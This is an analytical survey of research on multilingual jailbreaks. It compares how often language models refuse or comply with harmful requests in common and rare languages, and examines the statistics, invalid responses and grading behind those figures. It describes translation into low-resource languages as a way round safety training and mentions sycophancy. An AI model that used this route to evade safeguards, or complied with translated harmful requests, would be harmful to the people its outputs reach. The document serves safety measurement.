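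| Model | Harmful, high tier | Harmful, medium tier | Harmful, low tier | Harmless, high tier | Harmless, low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell by nine percentage points from the high tier to the medium tier and by another 35 from the medium tier to the low tier. Gemma refused almost as often in the medium tier as in the high tier, and in the low tier it refused more than twice as often as either of the other models. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86% of the harmful requests and Qwen refused 23%. A language's share of Common Crawl is the same for every model, so it can't explain this difference.

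Aziz and colleagues included harmless requests because a model might respond strangely to everything in a rare language. If the models also refused many harmless requests, their refusals of harmful ones would be weak evidence that they could tell the two apart. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low tier, and 6.5% without Yoruba, where refusals were unusually common. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful and 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so it hardly distinguished between them. In most of the other rare languages, the models refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, but still failed to refuse many harmful ones.

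A low refusal rate for harmless requests shows that the models usually attempt an answer, but not that they understand the question. Aziz and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice exam in four of the six low-tier languages. Before any modification, the models scored between 23.0% and 34.5%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The models may therefore have barely understood some of the harmful requests they did not refuse, and some of their responses may be incoherent. This means the 56% non-refusal rate for harmful low-tier requests is not an unsafe rate.

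The models in this study are small and date from 2024. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (published in November 2025) also included a larger open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. It used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, one of its datasets. The unsafe rates below, in percent, are averages of the published rates within each language tier. The high tier includes English, Spanish, German and Chinese. The medium tier is Arabic, Turkish and Korean, and the low tier is Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

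| Model | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 36.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 21.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.1 | 20.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8 | 8.8 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

All four open models were less safe in each lower tier. Size helped only a little. Llama 3.1 70B, with almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, still complied with 40% of the requests in the low tier. Qwen's larger version was much safer than the smaller one in common languages but only slightly safer in rare ones, so the larger version had a wider gap between tiers.

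Some newer open models do much better. Neuwinger and colleagues measured very low unsafe rates for Qwen3.5-27B, which shows that an open model can avoid a wide gap.

### Commercial models

GPT-4o's unsafe rate on HarmBench was 1.7 points higher in the low tier than in the high tier. That difference is about ten answers out of 600 and could easily be chance. Sonnet 4 was slightly safer in the low tier.

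The same study also used the 520 AdvBench instructions, which allows a comparison with 2023, when Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with 13.27% of them in Bengali. GPT-4o complied with 0.77% in Bengali and none in Swahili or Telugu. The comparison is rough because the two studies graded responses differently, and because OpenAI could have trained later models to refuse these specific instructions, which have been public since 2023. GPT-4o's unsafe rates on HarmBench are higher, between 3% and 8% depending on the language, and are probably a better guide to how it handles new requests.

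*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study mainly about English and Korean prompts on national security, repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. It used the same ten languages and collected 81,900 responses, two for each combination of prompt, language and model. The average unsafe rate was 22.2% in the high tier and 24.5% in the low tier. The gaps for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's frontier models were within ±1%, so most of the 2.3-point average gap must come from other developers' models.

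The study concludes that the gap "has largely closed". The evidence supports this for those three developers but is less convincing for the 13 models together. The study reports a p-value of 0.24, meaning that if the tiers were equally safe, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers presumably ran the test on aggregated results, because the high and low tiers contain about 57,000 responses between them, and a difference of 2.3 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance if each response counted separately.

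A smaller gap also doesn't mean the models are safer in rare languages. The low-tier unsafe rate of 24.5% is higher than the 14.92% that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT, and the high-tier rate has risen even more. The two studies tested different kinds of models and may have graded answers differently, so this is weak evidence that safety has declined. Still, the gap narrowed partly because the rate in common languages was higher than in the 2023 tests.

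*ROK-FORTRESS* also counts English in the high tier, which the original test did not. In the 2023 results, including English would have widened the gap, because it was the safest language. If English is now one of the least safe languages for some models, including it raises the high tier's average rate of unsafe answers and makes the gap look smaller.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that English was the least safe language across all 16 model configurations combined, although GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. In 300 hand-checked responses from configurations that were least safe in English, the model typically gave a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the rarer language.

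After the researchers corrected for poor comprehension, the unsafe rate in English was still six to nine points higher than in any of the low-resource languages. Poor comprehension could have lowered the rates in those languages, since a model that does not understand a request is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer, but the researchers found signs of it in only 2.2% of cases. Mismatched generalization doesn't predict a higher unsafe rate in English, because safety training should be most reliable in the language with the most safety data.

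Some reassuring recent figures for commercial models don't cover rare languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided 190 harmful requests into two parts: what the user asks the model to produce and the harmful subject. They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish and left the connecting words in English, which gave nine versions of every request. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests, depending on the version. Mistral Small 4 refused 73.7% to 88.4%, with the highest rate when the whole request was in English. Mixing these languages hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini's refusals, but this doesn't show how the model would respond in a rare language such as Swahili, since Chinese and Spanish each make up more than 4% of Common Crawl.

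*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a multilingual testing exercise, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against requests that would infringe intellectual property. Human annotators made the final decision on whether a response was acceptable, so these results depend less on judge models than most. However, an overall comparison of English with other languages can hide a large gap in a rare language if the common ones do well.

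The recent tests in *ROK-FORTRESS* and *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* also left out Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, the languages in which GPT-4 did worst. The improvement in commercial models since 2023 is best documented for languages such as Bengali and Swahili, which have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. Developers have more commercial reason to support those languages than Hmong or Scots Gaelic.

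## How much of the variation language share accounts for

MultiJail is small enough to work through by hand. The table below lists its nine languages other than English, from most to least common on the web, with the unsafe rates Deng and colleagues measured when they sent each request alone. Ranks are in brackets, where 1 marks the most common language or the lowest unsafe rate. Tied languages share their average rank. For Korean and Javanese, the table gives only the range of their tier and places them in the order Deng and colleagues list them.

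| Language | Share of Common Crawl (%) | ChatGPT unsafe rate (%) | GPT-4 unsafe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.87 (1) | 2.22 (1) | 3.49 (2.5) |
| Italian | 2.57 (2) | 2.86 (2) | 2.54 (1) |
| Vietnamese | 1.03 (3) | 7.94 (4.5) | 4.76 (5) |
| Arabic | 0.67 (4) | 6.03 (3) | 3.49 (2.5) |
| Korean | 0.1 to 1 (5) | 9.84 (7) | 3.81 (4) |
| Thai | 0.41 (6) | 18.10 (8) | 5.08 (6) |
| Bengali | 0.093 (7) | 28.25 (9) | 12.70 (9) |
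| Javanese | under 0.1 (8) | 8.57 (6) | 11.43 (8) |
| Swahili | 0.0077 (9) | 7.94 (4.5) | 6.35 (7) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if the rarest language always has the highest unsafe rate and so on down the list, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. With n languages and a difference d between each language's two ranks, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

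The rank correlation is 0.67 for ChatGPT (1 − 237 ÷ 720) and 0.85 for GPT-4, based on squared rank differences that add up to 39.5 and 18.5. Half of ChatGPT's total comes from Swahili, the rarest of the nine languages, in which ChatGPT was as safe as in Vietnamese. Moving Korean and Javanese to other positions within their tiers gives correlations from 0.60 to 0.72 for ChatGPT and from 0.81 to 0.86 for GPT-4.

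The ranking of languages by web share accounts for about 45% of the variation in their ranking by unsafe rate for ChatGPT and 71% for GPT-4. These percentages are the squares of the correlations between the two rankings. Adding English would raise the correlations to 0.76 and 0.89, because English has both the largest share and the lowest unsafe rate. But most safety training is also in English, so English is a poor test of whether web share itself matters.

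Bengali affects the tier averages much more than the rank correlations. Without it, ChatGPT's low-tier average is 8.26%, below the medium tier's 11.32%. GPT-4's low-tier average is 8.89%, still more than twice its medium-tier average. The rank correlations hardly change (0.71 for ChatGPT and 0.85 for GPT-4), since a rank correlation doesn't depend on how far Bengali is ahead of the other languages.

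### Sampling error and the number of languages

Each rate in the table comes from 315 prompts. The standard error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 315), where p is the true unsafe rate. For Swahili this is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way. For Bengali the margin is about 5 points.

Sampling error therefore can't explain why ChatGPT was 20 points less safe in Bengali than in Swahili, but it does make the order in the middle of the table unreliable. ChatGPT gave 19 unsafe answers in Arabic, 25 in Vietnamese, 25 in Swahili, 27 in Javanese and 31 in Korean, and another set of prompts could easily change the order of these five. The correlation is 0.60 rather than 0.67 when calculated from the average rates in the three randomised reruns by Deng and colleagues.

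With 31,500 prompts per language, the margins would be a tenth as wide, and researchers would know ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Swahili almost exactly, but they would still have only nine languages from which to judge the effect of language share. With nine languages, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.93 for ChatGPT and from about 0.4 to 0.97 for GPT-4. If ChatGPT's correlation of 0.67 had come from 30 languages, the interval would be about 0.40 to 0.83. These intervals are calculated as if the languages were a random sample, but researchers choose them, often because a translator is available.

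### Variation within tiers

A tester who knows only a language's tier can do no better than guess the tier's average. The proportion of variation that tiers account for is therefore the spread of the tier averages divided by the total spread of the languages:

R² = sum of squared differences between tiers ÷ total sum of squared differences

The table below applies this to the MultiJail rates and to the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in 23 languages. The last column gives the average R² we would expect if the languages were sorted into three tiers at random. That average is far from zero when there are few languages.

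| Model | Outcome | Languages | R² for tier | R² expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unsafe rate | 9 | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | Unsafe rate | 9 | 75% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal of harmful requests | 23 | 90% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal of harmful requests | 23 | 80% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal of harmful requests | 23 | 80% | 9% |

Tier predicts jailbreak success hardly better than chance for ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT is one of the best-known examples of the gap between tiers. It predicts success very well for the three small open models. Most of this predictive power comes from the difference between the low tier and the other tiers, so these figures do not show that share predicts much among languages above 0.1% of the web.

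There are also large exceptions to the pattern across tiers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-tier language, a lower rate than in six of the seven medium-tier languages. Within the medium tier, it refused 50.5% in Korean and 76.6% in Hebrew. In the low tier, Qwen refused 4.4% in Amharic and 41.4% in Sinhala.

Some of the variation within tiers may come from the subjects of the prompts. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT was unusually unsafe when asked about weapons in Bengali and about substance abuse in Thai. A language's average then depends partly on how many prompts a dataset has on each subject, which is unrelated to that language's share of the web.

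### One web share, many models

Of the six low-tier languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, Swahili had the highest rate of harmful refusals in Gemma (86.2%) and the second lowest in Qwen (22.9%). No single formula based on web share alone can fit both results, because it would give Swahili the same rank in both models.

Across all six languages, the rank correlation between the two models' refusal rates for harmful requests is −0.43. This exaggerates the disagreement, because Qwen also refused many harmless requests in Yoruba. Subtracting each model's refusal rate for harmless requests better measures how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and raises the correlation to 0.37. The models still rank the languages quite differently, with Swahili first for Gemma and fourth for Qwen.

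On MultiJail, ChatGPT was much safer in Swahili than in Bengali, but SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, had a higher unsafe rate in Swahili (30.48%) than in Bengali (26.03%). Its unsafe rate was only 6.03% in Javanese, one of the languages it was built for.

These disagreements may arise because developers used different amounts of Swahili in pretraining, wrote different safety data, or built tokenizers that split Swahili into different numbers of tokens. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure properties of each model as well as each language's web share.

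### A regression that could separate the predictors

Kanepajs and colleagues modelled the probability of an unsafe answer with a single slope for language share. A fuller model would add the main rival predictors and allow for differences that none of them captures:

log-odds of an unsafe answer = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(share) + β₂ × fertility + β₃ × distance + u(prompt) + v(language)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each remaining term has a separate job:

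- **β₁ × log₁₀(share)** is the effect of language share when fertility and distance stay the same. A negative β₁ means that unsafe answers become more likely as the share falls.
- **β₂ × fertility** covers tokenization. If a tokenizer breaks a harmful word into many fragments, the model may not connect it with the requests it learned to refuse. Fertility depends on the tokenizer, so it can differ between models for the same language.
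- **β₃ × distance** covers how unlike English a language is, for example in word order or case endings. If refusals learned in English carry over more easily to similar languages, Dutch should be safer than an equally common language with a very different grammar.
- **u(prompt)** allows some requests to be harder to refuse than others in every language.
- **v(language)** is whatever makes a language more or less safe after the three predictors have done their work.

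The terms u and v are random effects. The regression treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. Without v, it would treat MultiJail's 2,835 non-English responses from ChatGPT as 2,835 separate pieces of evidence about language share, and β₁ would look far more certain than it is. Including v accounts for whatever is peculiar to Swahili and shared by all 315 Swahili responses. Comparing the variance of v with and without the share term shows how much of the variation between languages share accounts for. A study of several language models needs two more random effects, one for each model and one for each combination of model and language. The second would absorb cases such as Swahili in Gemma and Qwen.

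A simplified version of the model fits a straight line to the log-odds of an unsafe answer in the seven MultiJail languages that have an exact share in the table above. The slope is −0.62 for ChatGPT and −0.40 for GPT-4, so each tenfold fall in share multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.9 for ChatGPT and 1.5 for GPT-4. For ChatGPT, the line predicts unsafe rates of about 11% in Bengali and 20% in Swahili, but the actual rates were 28% and 8%. In the full model, v would have to be large and positive for Bengali and large and negative for Swahili, unless fertility or distance explained the difference.

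The main difficulty is that the predictors are correlated with each other (collinearity). A language with little text online contributes little to a tokenizer's training data, so the tokenizer usually splits its words into more pieces (higher fertility). Many rare languages also belong to families far from English. If every rare language in a sample has high fertility, researchers can't tell from the data whether rarity or fertility is responsible for unsafe answers. When two predictors correlate at 0.8, the variance of each estimated slope is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A study would need almost three times as many languages to make up for this.

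Nine languages are too few, because fitting an intercept and three slopes would leave only five degrees of freedom to estimate how much languages differ for other reasons. Researchers can do better by choosing languages that break the usual pattern, such as rare languages close to English and common ones far from it. Comparing models with different tokenizers also helps, because fertility then varies while each language's web share stays fixed.

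### What studies with these predictors found

Three recent studies used some of these predictors, but none measured jailbreaks. Two measured models' accuracy on test questions, and the third measured agreement with a user's opinions.

The closest analysis to the regression above comes from Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 templates for school-level maths problems from an existing English dataset, checked and corrected them, and translated them into 14 other languages. They generated 20 problems from each template in each of the 15 languages. They tested open models of many sizes on these problems and fitted a regression with random effects for template, language, model and model-language combination.

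The study measured language share as the logarithm of the number of Common Crawl pages, and distance by comparing 103 grammatical features of each language with those of English. Its languages were chosen to reduce collinearity, and they include a series of Germanic languages, from Icelandic to English, that are closely related but differ greatly in size.

Language share was the strongest language predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in language share added 0.77 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which roughly doubles the odds. The same increase in distance from English lowered the log-odds by 0.25. Because distance and fertility correlated at 0.8, the researchers replaced fertility with relative fertility, which compares a model's fertility in a language with the average for all models in that language. Relative fertility had no clear effect (−0.04, p = 0.19).

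This does not rule out tokenization as a cause. Relative fertility only tests whether a model does worse than others when its tokenizer splits a language more finely than theirs do. If every tokenizer splits Marathi badly, the damage appears in the regression as an effect of distance, as Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge.

The language predictors accounted for 92% of the variation between languages in average difficulty, but only 23% of the variation specific to particular model-language pairs. Share and distance can predict which languages are hard for models in general, but they are poor predictors of which model will have trouble with which language, which is consistent with the contrast between Gemma and Qwen in Swahili. In a test on languages left out of the fitting, the average error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's overall difficulty and 6.0 for a specific model in that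 language. Adding results from just ten templates in the new language reduced the model-specific error to 4.2 points.

Part of the unexplained variation probably comes from using each language's share of the web instead of its share of each model's training data. The models included Apertus, whose pretraining data is about 40% English, EuroLLM (50%) and two generations of OLMo (90%). Enevoldsen and colleagues report that the gap between English and other languages was largest in the OLMo models and reversed in Apertus. They caution that these families also differ in post-training and age.

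The 92% figure may or may not hold for jailbreaks. More training data should nearly always help a model solve maths problems, but it could raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers. The maths study also includes no language as rare on the web as Zulu or Hmong, for which the relation with unsafe answers may change direction.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, looked at fertility more directly. They gave multiple-choice exams in 16 African languages to ten models whose tokenizers were available, then regressed accuracy on fertility separately for each model in each of five subjects. All 50 slopes were negative, meaning accuracy was lower where words were split into more tokens. The steepest was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 18.5 percentage points lower. Individually, 24 slopes were statistically significant,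 and 12 remained so after correction for multiple tests.

All 50 slopes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be, because the regressions reuse the same languages. If two or three of these languages have both high fertility and little training data, they could tilt all 50 lines. The regressions don't include language share, and Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training data. Their results are therefore compatible with Enevoldsen and colleagues' finding that fertility adds little once other predictors are in the model.

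*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* examines a behavior closer to safety, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. It tested six open models in 38 languages by checking which of two prepared replies each model assigned a higher probability, one that agreed with the user or one that disagreed or refused. Because the models didn't have to write anything, poor writing in rare languages could not affect the result.

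The study sorted languages into three tiers based on the Joshi taxonomy. The share of variation in sycophancy that the tiers accounted for ranged from 32% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. Adding language family and script raised this range to 61–91%. However, adding predictors to a regression can't lower R². Families and scripts need many terms, and with only 38 languages they would explain a fair amount of variation by chance. They also overlap with the tiers. The study found more sycophancy in languages with their own script, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, but those three are among the five languages in its lowest tier.

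The study also claims causal evidence that fertility drives sycophancy. It reports a strong correlation between the two in Mistral and Qwen, and notes that Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts well, were about as safe in its low-resource tier as in common languages. But both models' training data also included more Indian text, which could have the same effect.

The study also greatly overstates fertility, the number of tokens per word, for Khmer, Lao and Burmese. It treats anything between two spaces as a word, but these languages don't regularly put spaces between words, so a whole phrase counts as one word. Responses in these languages were among the most sycophantic in the study, so the error would strengthen the correlation even if tokenization had no effect.

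### Predicting individual responses

The results so far concern averages for whole languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tried to predict individual responses to MultiJail, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a school exam, this method estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the pupils are language models and a right answer is a safe one:

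log-odds of a safe answer = discrimination × [(model safety + model's adjustment for the language) − (prompt hardness + language difficulty + prompt's extra hardness in that language)]

Discrimination is how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. The researchers fitted the statistical model to 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations, which they made by running 16 commercial models with different amounts of randomness. The statistical model does not include language share. It estimates each language's difficulty from the responses, so the difficulty estimates can reflect differences between languages whatever their cause.

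The study scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen unsafe response than to a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the researchers held out a random fifth of the data, the full model scored 0.940, while a method that used only the average unsafe rate in each language scored 0.531.

For these models, knowing the language of a request barely helps to predict whether a particular answer will be unsafe. Language share can't do better, because it only estimates a language's unsafe rate, and the measured rate is a better predictor. Even for GPT-4 in 2023, whose unsafe rates closely followed the tiers, scoring each response by its language's measured unsafe rate gives an AUC of only 0.66. Whether an answer is unsafe depends much more on the request and the model than on the language.

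The figure in the newer study is lower partly because languages have opposite effects in different models. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate of all ten languages. These include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which had an average unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Averaging the Grok models with the GPT models, which often did worst in rare languages, cancels out much of the effect of language. However, the 22 configurations come from only three developers, which makes them weaker evidence of a general reversal.

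The researchers also hid all the responses in one language at a time and predicted them from the other nine. The item-response model had an AUC of 0.875, while methods that looked up past results for the language fell to chance because they had none. This shows that a model's safety and a prompt's hardness carry over well to a new language, but not that the method can predict how unsafe the language will be overall, because AUC measures only the order of the risks. Halving the predicted risk of every Swahili response, for example, would not change the AUC for Swahili.

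Predicting results for a new family of models was harder. When the researchers held out one developer's models, the item-response model scored 0.834. A simple lookup of the other developers' average unsafe rate for the same prompt in the same language did better, at 0.863.

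## Incoherent answers, translation and grading errors

A model can have a low unsafe rate in a language because it refuses harmful requests or because it writes nonsense. To separate the two, the unsafe rate can be written as a product:

unsafe rate = chance of a valid response × conditional unsafe rate

A valid response either complies or refuses. The conditional unsafe rate is the percentage of valid responses that comply:

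conditional unsafe rate = 100 × unsafe ÷ (unsafe + safe)

The table below applies this to GPT-4's responses to the 520 AdvBench instructions, using the labels from Yong and colleagues. In Zulu, for example, 53.08% of responses were unsafe and 17.12% were refusals, so 70.20% were valid. The conditional unsafe rate is therefore 53.08 ÷ 70.20, or 75.6%. The last column gives the lowest and highest unsafe rates possible if every response had been valid.

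| Language | Unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Invalid (%) | Conditional unsafe rate (%) | Possible range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 | 75.6 | 53–83 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 | 48.8 | 43–55 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 | 86.2 | 29–95 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 | 46.6 | 16–82 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 | 14.1 | 13–19 |
| Thai | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 | 10.8 | 10–14 |
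| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1 |

GPT-4's unsafe rate in Hmong was about half its rate in Zulu, even though it refused only 24 requests in Hmong, compared with 89 in Zulu. Hmong looks safer only because two thirds of the responses were invalid. Guarani had just as many invalid responses, but more than half of the valid ones were refusals, which partly explains its low unsafe rate.

Leaving out invalid responses raises the average for the four low-resource languages from 35.2% to 64.3%. The high-tier average stays at 3.4%, and the medium-tier average rises only from 8.3% to 8.6%. Incoherent responses therefore made the gap between tiers look smaller in this study.

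Incoherent answers can also exaggerate a gap, depending on what researchers count. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals and told their judge model to label garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals. Such responses lower a model's refusal rate, which makes it look less safe, but they also lower its unsafe rate, which makes it look safer.

### Why unsafe rates can fall in the rarest languages

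Mismatched generalization predicts that the unsafe rate will eventually fall as language share shrinks. The unsafe rate is the chance of a valid response multiplied by the conditional unsafe rate, which is the share of valid responses that are unsafe. It falls once the chance of a valid response shrinks by a larger factor than the conditional rate grows. GPT-4's conditional rate was 1.14 times as high in Hmong as in Zulu, but its chance of a valid response was only 0.48 times as high, so its unsafe rate was 0.54 times as high. Because the conditional rate can't exceed 100%, continued loss of coherence must eventually lower the unsafe rate.

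The same thing happened with one of the open models that Deng and colleagues tested on MultiJail. Each cell below gives the unsafe rate followed by the conditional unsafe rate, in percent.

| Model | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier | Invalid responses in low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.3 / 4.4 | 11.3 / 11.5 | 14.9 / 16.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 4.1 / 4.2 | 10.2 / 10.8 | 6.4 |
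| Llama 2 (chat) | 2.2 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 1.7 / 2.5 | 33.1 |
| Vicuna | 40.3 / 44.0 | 42.8 / 56.9 | 28.8 / 75.3 | 61.8 |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 4.9 / 5.0 | 12.0 / 12.9 | 20.9 / 38.1 | 45.3 |

Vicuna's unsafe rate was lowest in the low tier, but its conditional unsafe rate was highest there. In Bengali, 74.6% of its responses were invalid and only 1.9% were safe. Vicuna had no safety tuning of its own, but its training data included users' conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it may have learned some refusals from them, probably mostly in common languages.

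When Llama 2 gave a valid response, it complied at almost the same rate in rare, low-tier languages as in high-tier ones. This comparison is uncertain because many of its responses were invalid.

The correction makes little difference for ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also can't explain why ChatGPT was as safe in Swahili as in Vietnamese, since only one of its 315 Swahili responses was invalid.

Invalid responses now seem to be rare in commercial models, at least in the languages MultiJail covers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that only 0.7% of the MultiJail responses it collected were invalid or missing. But MultiJail doesn't include Hmong or Guarani, where invalid responses mattered most.

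### The problem with leaving out invalid responses

The conditional unsafe rate covers only the requests to which a model gave a valid response, and the mix of those requests may differ between languages. Suppose a test has 100 simple and 100 complicated requests, and a model complies with 20% of the simple requests it understands and 60% of the complicated ones. If it understands everything in one language, its conditional unsafe rate is 40%. In a rarer language, it understands all the simple requests but only 20 of the complicated ones, so it complies with 32 of 120 requests (20 simple and 12 complicated), or 27%. The rate falls even though the model is just as likely to comply with any given request it understands.

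A model may also need to understand less of a request to refuse it than to answer it. Yong and colleagues describe responses in which GPT-4 explained a sensitive term, such as what a virus is, and ignored the rest of the instruction. If a model can refuse after recognising one alarming word but must understand the whole sentence to comply, partly understood requests will produce refusals and invalid responses but few unsafe ones. The conditional rate would then understate how often the model would comply if it fully understood the requests.

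The lower end of each possible range in the first table assumes that GPT-4 would have refused every request that got an invalid response, and the upper end assumes that it would have complied with all of them. The ranges for Hmong and Zulu overlap heavily, so it isn't certain that GPT-4 was more willing to comply in Hmong. The lower end for Guarani, 16%, is above the upper end for every medium- and high-tier language except Bengali. The lower ends for the other three low-resource languages are above Bengali's upper end too, so no assumption about invalid responses could remove most of the gap.

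*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* treats invalid responses as "missing at random", which assumes that they are no more or less likely to hide an unsafe answer than comparable valid responses. The assumption hardly matters when 0.7% of responses are missing, but it could determine the result when two thirds are missing, as in Hmong.

### Whether the unsafe answers are useful

A valid, unsafe response may still be of little use to an attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an example from Yong and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered a request about explosives in Scots Gaelic. The original paper printed only the beginning of the response. Souly, Lu and colleagues generated three full responses, which began much like the original but continued with generic advice about planning, building and testing, and contained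 no usable information.

Three responses to one request can't show how often answers are vacuous or incoherent, although Souly and colleagues say that the outputs generally were. Yong and colleagues did not label responses for quality, so GPT-4 could have given real help with far fewer than the 43% of Scots Gaelic requests it failed to refuse. But they report that many of GPT-4's responses in low-resource languages were coherent, on topic and harmful after translation.

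To measure usefulness, Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a judge that scores each response:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge separately rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A response that complies but gets 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing would score (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.38.

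Human raters scored 1,361 responses for how much they would help an attacker. On average, the StrongREJECT judge scored the responses 0.01 higher than the raters did, while an older judge that checked only for refusal scored them 0.35 higher. Because the raters were grading usefulness, the larger gap doesn't show that the older judge was bad at detecting refusals.

The StrongREJECT judge also marks a response as refused if it is irrelevant or contains no specific help. A score of zero in Zulu could therefore mean that the model refused, misunderstood the request or gave a vague answer. The score is useful for estimating how much harm a jailbreak could do, but it is a poor test of mismatched generalization, which is about whether refusals fail.

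Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, including translation into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Most of the methods did not produce high-quality harmful answers. The most effective ones used a second language model to rewrite the request.

Two experiments tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. The first applied the 37 methods to requests for Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to drop its safety tuning. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so differences in its scores should reflect its ability rather than its willingness. The second applied the methods to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both, the methods that produced the fewest refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower performance the most.

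Part of this relationship may come from counting refusals by searching responses for typical refusal phrases, which treats gibberish as a non-refusal. A jailbreak that scrambles a request beyond recognition would appear to defeat safety training while also lowering exam scores, even if it never got a harmful answer. A search for English phrases would also miss a refusal in Zulu unless someone translated it first.

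Translation into a rare language probably still lowers the quality of answers, since models generally know less and write less well in them. The average help an attacker gets per request is the unsafe rate multiplied by the average usefulness of the unsafe answers, so unsafe rates probably overstate the practical risk in rare languages compared with common ones. The protection from lower-quality answers weakens as models improve in those languages.

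Souly and colleagues also criticise AdvBench for repetition, since 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. If a model handles this subject badly in Zulu, the same weakness can count up to 24 times. Yong and colleagues used the same requests in every language, so repetition can't create a gap between languages by itself, but it makes each language's rate less certain than 520 independent requests would.

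### Translation errors in the prompts

Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether GPT-4's invalid responses came from badly translated prompts or from the model's weakness in these languages. Bad translation could also raise the unsafe rate by making a request milder, or lower it by turning the request into nonsense.

To test the effect of machine translation, Deng and colleagues replaced MultiJail's human translations with machine translations. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate in the nine languages was 10.19% with human translations and 11.15% with machine translations, a difference of about 27 responses in 2,835. Bad machine translation therefore can't be the main reason ChatGPT was less safe in these languages than in English, where its rate was 0.63%. The comparison didn't include Zulu, Hmong or Guarani, for which machine translation may be worse.

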